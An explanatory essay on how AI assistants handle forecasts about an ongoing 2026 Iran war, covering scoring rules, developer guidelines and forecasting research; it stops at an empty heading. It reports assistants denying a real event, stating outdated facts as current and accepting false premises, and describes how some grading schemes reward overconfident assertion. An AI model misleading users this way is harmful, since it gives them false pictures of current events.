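# How an AI assistant should answer questions about the long-term consequences of events still unfolding

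## The kind of question, and what developers ask of their assistants

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask assistants for recipes and computer code, but also how current events will turn out, such as whether a market crash will end in a depression or what an epidemic will do to a generation of schoolchildren. People have long put such questions to historians, intelligence analysts and newspaper columnists. The questions are hard for anyone to answer because the outcome is not yet settled.

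One example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first week, someone might have asked an assistant, "What will the Iran war change in the long run?" This question would have been unusual in three ways.

The war was unfinished, and most of the decisions that would shape its consequences had not yet been made. Unlike a columnist, an assistant was also limited by a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Unless it searched the news, a model with a cutoff in 2025 had no information that the war existed.

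Consequences "in the long run" might come in 2031 or 2046, so nobody could check an answer about them against next week's news.

The asker wanted a judgment right away, perhaps because they had family in Tehran or a shipping contract to renew. Advice to ask again in 2036 would have been sound, but it wouldn't have helped them.

The task is easier when any one of these features is missing. A historian of the 1973 oil embargo knows how it ended. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's oil price finds out tomorrow whether the method works, and can adjust it. A scholar with no deadline can wait for the archives to open.

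To say what the war changed, we also have to compare the world after the war with one in which it never happened, and nobody will ever observe that world. If Iran's economy is smaller in 2036 than in 2025, the reason may be the war or the sanctions that were already in place. So even a reader who waits ten years will learn what happened but still have to argue about how much of it the war caused.

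### Two ways to fail

One bad answer is a confident prophecy, such as "The war will bring down the Islamic Republic within five years and leave Saudi Arabia as the leading power in the Gulf."

The opposite failure is the empty hedge: "The long-term effects are complex, depend on many factors and remain to be seen."

The prophecy at least tells the reader something, and events could prove it wrong. But it expresses a certainty that nobody could have had in March 2026, and to the reader it sounds just like a well-founded claim.

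The hedge is true, but it would be just as true of a flood or a pension reform as of the war. No outcome in 2036 could contradict it, so it gives readers no reason to expect one future over another. Four paragraphs of considerations on each side have the same defect if the assistant doesn't say which considerations weigh more.

Qualifying an answer is harmless in itself. "Iran will probably stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though a second round of strikes would make it much more likely to leave" contains two informative qualifications. "Probably" shows which outcome is more likely, and the clause about further strikes identifies an event to watch for.

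### How to state a forecast and how to score it

That treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons, makes a convenient example, because membership is a matter of public record. Imagine that on 7 March 2026 an assistant put the chance that Iran would still be a party to it on 1 March 2031 at 70%. (The figure is invented, and so are the other numbers in this example.)

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date when someone can judge it. A forecast resolves when events settle it. This forecast has a horizon of just under five years and resolves on 1 March 2031, when anyone can look up whether Iran is still a party. "Iran will be weaker" cannot resolve until somebody specifies in what respect, by what measure and when.

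To reach a figure like 70%, forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases. If someone found 20 cases of states that were attacked while they belonged to an arms treaty, and 16 of those states were still members five years later, the base rate of staying would be 80%. The 20 cases are the reference class. The forecaster then considers how Iran differs from them, and might lower the estimate to 70%.

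Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often their claims come true. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. Calibration is valuable, but it isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If half of a set of yes-or-no questions turn out yes, a forecaster who answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which ones will.

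The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, detects this. In its simplest form it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If Iran is still in the treaty on the day, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If Iran has left, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

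The cautious forecaster can therefore do better on a single question, but the comparison changes over many questions. The last column below gives the average penalty for someone who assigns the same probability to 100 claims, 70 of which come true.

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not | Average over the 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
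| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who gives every claim 100% scores worse than one who gives every claim 50%. Even exaggerating from 70% to 90% erases the forecaster's entire advantage over answering 50%. The table omits the empty hedge because it contains no probability to score, and even treating it as 50% would be generous.

The small gap between 0.25 and 0.21 fairly reflects how much a 70% forecaster knows. Someone who knows enough to give claims a 90% chance, and sees nine in ten of them come true, averages 0.09. The score improves with knowledge and with candor about its limits, so an assistant needs both.

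### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave. These documents are relevant to questions like the one about Iran, though neither is mainly about forecasting.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. It asks for calibrated uncertainty. It calls one kind of empty hedge "epistemic cowardice", defined as "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people", and treats it as a breach of honesty, which is a more serious fault than poor service.

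Because the definition includes the word "deliberately", it arguably does not cover a model that produces "remains to be seen" out of habit, with nobody to placate. The constitution covers that case under helpfulness, where Askell and colleagues reject help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind and add that an unhelpful answer is never trivially safe. For confident prophecies, the relevant rule is that Claude should never create a false impression, whether by a false statement or by framing and selective emphasis. An answer that listed only the signs that Iran's government was about to fall would break this rule even if every sign were real.

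Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward those views could affect society more than one person doing the same. They also write that Claude may still share its views and should favor ways of answering that help people weigh evidence for themselves. Claude can therefore offer a forecast about a war, and the natural way to follow this guidance is to give the estimate along with the cases and reasons behind it. A reader who thinks the cases are a poor comparison can then say so and arrive at a different number.

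OpenAI's guidance is more specific. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook, tells the assistant in a section headed "Express uncertainty" to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more explicit the assistant should be. The section is a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of authority for instructions, so the context of a conversation can override it without an explicit instruction.

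OpenAI lists five sources of uncertainty, including "predictions of future states." The Iran question also involves at least two others. One is outdated information, since the war continues past the model's knowledge cutoff. The other is what OpenAI calls inherent limitations of the world, where no definitive answer is possible. OpenAI's examples of these include historical counterfactuals, and the word "change" implies one, because it compares Iran with what it would have been without the war. A search fixes outdated information but can't settle the counterfactual.

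OpenAI tells the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. The assistant may still give a range for an uncertain quantity. For example, it may answer "100-150" when asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but OpenAI marks the falsely exact "127" as a violation. By default, then, an assistant may give a range for next year's oil price but should not say there is a 70% chance that Iran will stay in a treaty. People disagree about whether this default serves readers.

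In OpenAI's most relevant example, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, and Acme has not given its reasons. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it simply asserts a reason, or if it says only that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation at this point. The approved answer reports what people have suggested, adds another possible motive and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI says the noncommittal answer conflicts with the chain of command, its rules on whose instructions the assistant must follow, because it doesn't give the user what they asked for.

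The example is a limited guide to forecasting. Acme's directors already have their reasons, and the approved answer can simply list two possible reasons without ranking them. But someone who asks about the Iran war learns little from a list of two possible futures that doesn't indicate which is more likely.

OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). That value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI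 Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The general duty to be open about uncertainty therefore survives, but it is less clear whether the detailed lines do. The default against percentages reads like a style rule, so it could plausibly have been cut. The Acme example and the ranking of outcomes discussed below are matters of substance, and Mowshowitz's overall verdict gives some reason to expect that they remain. But a general verdict can't confirm any particular sentence, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the 2025 wording should first check the current text.

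These documents also don't show how assistants actually answer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin reports the same admission about the new version. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior may fall short of the constitution.

### Why "right" and "wrong" fit forecasts poorly

In the 2025 section on uncertainty, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a "confident right answer", a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a "confident wrong answer".

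For many questions this is sensible. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, which is a string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from the text. The correct answer is already determined, and a tool can produce it. An assistant should give the string without an apology or, if it does not know it, say so rather than make one up.

The treaty forecast, which gave Iran a 70% chance of staying, is hard to place in the ranking. If Iran leaves in 2029, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Iran staying wouldn't show it was right either, since a forecaster who had said 55% or 95% could claim the same success. The ranking would then label all three forecasts "hedged right answer", although they give the reader very different information.

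The problem is worse if a developer uses the ranking to grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. Of 100 well-calibrated forecasts at 70%, about 30 will be hedged wrong answers, which OpenAI ranks below giving no answer. The assistant did nothing wrong in those 30 cases and could not have identified them beforehand.

OpenAI's ranking puts the outcomes in order but doesn't say how far apart they are, and an assistant's best way of answering depends on those distances. Suppose that a developer follows the ranking and awards 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right one, 0 for silence, −1 for a hedged wrong one and −2 for a confident wrong one. On claims that come true 70% of the time, flat assertion averages 0.8 points and hedging averages 0.4. Assertion still scores higher on claims that come true 51% of the time, so a model trained on those points would learn to state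 predictions flatly even when they were barely more likely than not to come true. Raising the penalty for a confident wrong answer from 2 points to 10 preserves OpenAI's order, but assertion on the 70% claims then averages −1.6 points, so hedging scores higher.

However, OpenAI did not offer the ranking as a way to score forecasts. Directly below it, the company adds that the assistant should still express uncertainty, and should use reasoning and tools to become more confident where it can. That is good advice for forecasts too, up to a point. Research may raise an assistant's confidence on the treaty question from 50% to 70%, but it will not raise it to 100%, because the outcome also depends on decisions that people in Tehran, Washington and Jerusalem have yet to make.

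Probability estimates can be judged right or wrong over a body of forecasts. If an assistant gives 70% to 100 separate claims and only 50 come true, it is overconfident; a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in ten thousand times. Ten claims give much weaker evidence, since a calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. One claim gives almost no evidence unless the forecast was extreme. A single failure refutes a prophecy stated as certain and is strong evidence against a forecast of 99%.

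The 100 claims also need to concern different events. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 users who all send Claude the same message, and treating the reply as a policy toward the whole group. This is useful for thinking about tone and harm but misleading for accuracy, because 1,000 people who ask whether Iran will stay in the treaty are all asking about one outcome. If the answer leans the wrong way, it misleads all of them. A hundred different claims about the war are not much better evidence, because a single event, such as a change of government in Tehran, could make dozens of them wrong together. To find out whether an assistant's 70% forecasts are reliable, someone has to collect its forecasts about other wars, and about epidemics, crashes and elections.

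## How well people and models have foreseen long-term consequences

Researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts since the 1980s, first from human experts and later from language models, the programs behind AI assistants. Some of the experts' forecasts were for 25 years ahead. Most of the model forecasts that have been scored were for a few weeks or months ahead, because models good enough to be worth testing have existed for only a few years.

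### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For a typical question, they estimated how likely something was to stay about the same, go up or go down.

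The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Tetlock compared this performance to that of a "dart-throwing chimp". Simple rules that extended the recent trend did better than the experts. The experts were also overconfident. Roughly 15% of the events they called impossible happened.

Some experts did better than the average suggests. Those who drew on many ideas and revised their views, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast more accurately than the hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big theory. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty, where they knew enough to build a persuasive story. An assistant that has read widely about Iran could also build a persuasive but wrong story about its future.

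### Recognizing a turning point at the time

Someone who asks what the war will change is also asking how important it will turn out to be. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can judge this while events are happening, using two million cables that the US State Department sent between 1973 and 1979. They used details such as how urgent or secret officials had rated each cable to calculate how important it had seemed when it was sent. Then they checked which cables historians had chosen, decades later, for a compendium of the most important ones, about one in a thousand.

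According to Scientific American, the cables that had seemed most important were only four percentage points more likely to be in the compendium than those that had seemed least important. Risi and colleagues concluded that historical significance is "extremely difficult to predict".

A difference of four percentage points is large when the average rate is 0.1%. If historians chose almost none of the lowest-rated cables, they chose about 4% of the highest-rated, or some forty times the average, so the officials' ratings were informative. Even so, about 96% of the cables officials rated most important didn't make the compendium. A war that kills a country's supreme leader is far more likely to matter than a typical cable, so the 4% figure doesn't apply to Iran, but the tendency to see too many turning points may still apply.

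In spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Hutcherson and colleagues asked about 700 behavioral scientists and 400 other Americans which way a range of social and psychological trends would move (*On the accuracy, media representation, and public perception of psychological scientists' judgments of societal change*, 2023). When compared with data from six months and a year later, the scientists' predictions were on average no more accurate than chance or the other Americans' predictions. Scientists who said they were experts on a particular trend did no better on it.

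*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) describes a test run by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large network of social scientists. The Collaborative gave 86 teams past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and asked them to forecast each month of the following year. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that repeats the historical average, or than the combined guesses of a sample of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, relied on past data and kept their own models simple.

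These forecasts covered a year at most. They began during one of the largest disruptions in decades, yet it was still hard to do better than predicting that things would stay about the same. An assistant should therefore have strong, specific reasons before it predicts that a shock will transform how people think or live over ten years. This result is weaker evidence about matters that a war affects directly, such as who governs Iran or how much oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz.

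### Models over weeks and months

Models improved quickly in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the probabilities models put on future events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

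By July 2026 several systems had caught up with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 against the superforecasters, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by that much through luck. It also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, often one-off ones. Models had already matched the superforecasters in May on the rest of the test, which consists of questions that a program generates from data series such as economic statistics and counts of violent incidents.

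The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on the questions models answer now. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable each year, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are about weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection matters for Iran, where much of the answer depends on what a few leaders will decide.

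Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price, itself a forecast, when they answer a market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than they would have by copying that price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. The best systems are therefore about as good as a crowd of bettors, which is impressive. But there is rarely a market price for questions like what the Middle East will look like in 2046, so an assistant answering them has no similar forecast to use.

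The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots are programs that look up the news, consult one or more language models and submit a probability. Metaculus takes the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred, divides the bots' by the professionals', and scores the bots at 100 times the natural logarithm of the result. A score of zero is a tie. The last column of the table shows, for each score, the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals had put at 70%.

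| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The first five scores come from *FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) and the last from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's separate summer cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

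All these contests have short horizons. Metaculus opened its spring questions between January and mid-April, and they resolved by the end of May, so all had horizons of less than five months. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts.

The leading systems also differ from ordinary assistants because they run long searches and combine many forecasts, and some use models trained for forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems (Alexander 2026, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

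An assistant that doesn't search is much further behind. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Someone who ignored the questions and always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The newest of those Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, have since been replaced, but any model without search lacks recent news. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a live test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when its makers removed search.

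### Five models in the first week of the Iran war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the Iran war. The war began after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which made it a fair test of foresight. The researchers used news reports and interviews with five people in the region to choose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March, when Iran apologized to neighboring countries.

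For each moment, five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) received the news published up to then. The pool grew from 158 articles at the start to 1,787 by the end, and the oldest were dropped when the text grew too long. Each model had to analyze the situation and then give a probability.

The researchers asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Each had at least a week to resolve. The paper is dated 18 March, so the longest horizon was about 19 days, and an event that hadn't happened by then counted as a "no" even if it could still happen later. They also asked five unscored questions at every moment. Three were about what the United States and Israel, Iran, and other major countries might do, and the other two were about whether the conflict would become a global war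 and how and when it would end.

Li and colleagues scored each forecast by how close the probability was to the outcome. A perfect forecaster would get 1, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini and Qwen.

This measure rewards exaggeration. On claims that come true 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can look better than they should, and they don't use the scores to rank the models. GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because it was more cautious.

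The models did best on economics and logistics, averaging 0.79. They averaged 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 both on its spread to other countries and on political signals and leadership. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the path from a blocked strait to higher fuel prices is easier to trace than the intentions of several governments reacting to one another. But the economic average comes from only nine questions and the political one from only seven. Some of the economic questions were also easy, such as whether attacks on a refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile.

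The models' mistakes on politics are more informative than the averages. When the researchers asked whether Britain was likely to join the war directly, Gemini gave a lot of weight to opposition politicians who were demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes. The lowest average, 0.55, came on 3 March, when the questions were about whether more countries would be drawn in, whether several would start ground operations and whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah. Claude scored 0.35 on those questions, worse than it would have scored by assigning 50% each time.

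One question was about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After strikes damaged the nuclear site at Natanz, Gemini's answer was that Iran's leaders would now see the treaty as a liability. Claude's was that a formal withdrawal was unlikely in the near term because it would invite immediate escalation. Li and colleagues concluded that many of the models had underestimated how long governments keep such commitments, even in a crisis that threatens their survival. That conclusion is based on about two weeks of war. It slightly supports the forecast that Iran will still be a member in 2031, but many more crises could occur in those five years.

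The models' answers to the open questions changed a great deal in eight days. Before the strikes, they all predicted a fairly quick settlement and described the American buildup mainly as pressure for a deal. Once the fighting had spread and the Strait of Hormuz had closed, they predicted that the fighting would pause from exhaustion rather than end in a political settlement. Claude's estimate of the time to a ceasefire framework went from 2–8 weeks to 6–12 weeks. By 6 March, GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi were predicting a frozen conflict in the long term.

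A person who asked about the end of the war on 27 February and again a week later would have received two quite different answers. Revising a forecast after bad news is reasonable, but nobody scored the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the later ones were better or just followed the headlines. An assistant that gives a long-term forecast in the first week of a war should warn the reader that its forecast may be different a week later.

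None of the models predicted a third world war, but as the conflict widened they began to call it a "globalized regional war" because it was disrupting energy supplies and air travel around the world. Forecasters who stretch a term this way can seem right whatever happens.

Gemini came closest to answering a long-term question after Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas on 2 March, when it wrote that importing countries would treat this as "a structural break rather than a temporary shock". That may turn out to be true, but it was only the third day of the war. Predicting next week's gas prices well is little evidence that a model can predict whether countries will still be avoiding Gulf suppliers in 2036.

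### Wars that the news neglects

The Iran war received extensive news coverage, and the researchers gave the models plenty of it. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) examines what models do with much less information. It compares the number of English-language news articles with the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries. Israel had about 64 articles per event, Iran about 12, and Myanmar 0.29.

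Nemkova then asked two models whether deaths from fighting would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. At first the models received only the name of the country and the dates. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases, although deaths rose that much in only 53. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in Iran, Israel, Poland and Belarus, where it predicted no rise in all 120 cases, although there were five. A simple statistical formula that used recent deaths, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either model.

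Nemkova thinks the models sorted countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. Adding three months of event counts to the question mostly made the models' answers worse.

Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores don't show how well a current assistant would do. The mistake is still easy to test for. If an assistant gives the same forecast for Sudan in a quiet month and a violent one, it is relying on the country's reputation.

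### How accuracy falls as the horizon grows

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study declined toward chance by about five years out. They saw no evidence that anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found a partial exception in forecasts about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the risk of change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists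 had no advantage even at short range. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on the subject, and short-term results give some indication of how far that is.

The specialists' lead depended on very few events, because few countries acquire nuclear weapons in 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues checked this by scoring the forecasts against imagined histories. The lead grew if they assumed that Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared if they assumed a nuclear war. Forecasts of rare events also look accurate even when the forecaster knows little. If 5% of borders change, someone who gives every border a 5% chance of changing gets a Brier score below 0.05.

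The treaty example shows why a good record over months doesn't settle much about years. Suppose that one forecaster thinks Iran has a 3% chance of leaving the treaty each year, and another thinks the chance is 6%. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Horizon | Chance of staying, at 3% a year | Chance of staying, at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 94% |
| 5 years | 86% | 73% |
| 25 years | 47% | 21% |

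If Iran is still a member after a year, both forecasters get almost perfect scores, and we learn very little about which is right. By the 25th year their forecasts are far apart. Even this calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, though a change of government or another war could easily change it.

The same difficulty affects how forecasters learn. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that people get little practice on long-term questions and may learn habits from short-term ones that mislead them over longer periods, such as assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think". Metaculus uses this rule in the standard instructions for its own bots, asking them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for a question that resolves within a few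 months. Over 20 years, however, small changes can add up, and a status quo that was likely to survive each month may be unlikely to last the whole period.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to check, and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

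In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two specialized systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a skilled person does, but all three could be making the same mistake. Alexander notes that there is little evidence about how well such systems answer long-term questions about whole societies, and doubts that they would beat the smart people a reader already trusts.

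An assistant can therefore answer some parts of the Iran question more confidently than others. If it has searched the news thoroughly, its estimate of oil prices in three months deserves about as much trust as a good professional's. Treaty membership changes slowly, so its forecast for 2031 should stay close to the base rate unless it has a specific reason to depart from it. Neither people nor models have a record that would justify a confident forecast of who will dominate the Gulf in 2046.

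The Iran question is partly about what the war itself will cause. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought models had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

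Even a good conditional forecast may not isolate what the war caused. Iran's economy might do badly in futures with a long war partly because a weak economy made the war longer. To measure how well models separate causation from correlation, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. They can check a model's causal forecasts against those replays, though a model that does well in the game might still forecast a real war's effects badly.

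## Establishing what has happened and dividing the question into parts

Before an assistant answers a question about long-term consequences, it has to establish the current situation accurately. It should then divide a broad question such as "What will the war change?" into smaller ones whose answers can be checked against later events.

### Mistaking the knowledge cutoff for today

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, suggested that the claim came from misinformation or a hypothetical scenario. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's assistant avoided the mistake.

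ChatGPT probably failed the first time because it didn't search the web, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains. Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, but when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching is slow and costly, so an automatic system chooses which questions seem to need it, and sometimes it misses one.

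*LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, warns that models that can search may not recognize a question as time-sensitive unless the wording makes it obvious. "What will the Iran war change in the long run?" contains no date and no word like "latest". A model with a cutoff in late 2025 could take it to mean the twelve-day war of June 2025 and write a fluent answer about the wrong war. An assistant should search whenever the event might still be going on. If it can't search, it should say when its information ends and not deny that the event happened.

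Telling the model today's date helps less than one might expect. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treated as the present by asking them what year it was and by giving them openings such as "In 2025 there" to see whether they continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". When the researchers instructed models to assume a different year, the stated year changed as instructed 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by the verb tenses did so only 1.7% of the time.

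These were fairly small open models, so the leading assistants may do better. But an assistant that made the same mistake could know that it is December 2026 and still write that Iran "might close" the Strait of Hormuz, months after Iran closed it.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

The largest body of evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

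They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, where a cited page didn't support the claim or the assistant cited nothing. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%, and missing context in 14%.

Assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. In 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

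The assistants also rarely admitted ignorance, declining only 17 of 3,113 questions. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT said, in its own voice, that Marine Le Pen's legal troubles were "a turning point in French politics". The study of diplomatic cables showed how hard it is to recognize turning points at the time, so an assistant should at least say who judged an event to be one. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists both an over-confident tone and refusing to answer legitimate news questions as errors.

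Broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, and the models they tested are long out of date. The share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% over six months. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

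Newer tests are more encouraging. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reports. The best answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, only hours after the events. But when the researchers included a false premise in the questions, models that had scored 88–96% scored only 19–70%. One model accepted invented facts 64% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested.

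The broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard got a better result when they put 30 questions based on false claims from foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the claims more often than the search engines did. But several models repeated false claims, including about wars, to staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), even after it had published corrections. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how it asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated facts as current.

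The assistant has to look up a premise before accepting or rejecting it, because no fixed level of skepticism avoids both of these failures. A model trained to doubt surprising premises will deny that Maduro was in custody, while one trained to accept them will explain the consequences of the Islamic Republic's fall to a user who wrongly believes it has fallen.

### Separating confirmed reports from contested ones

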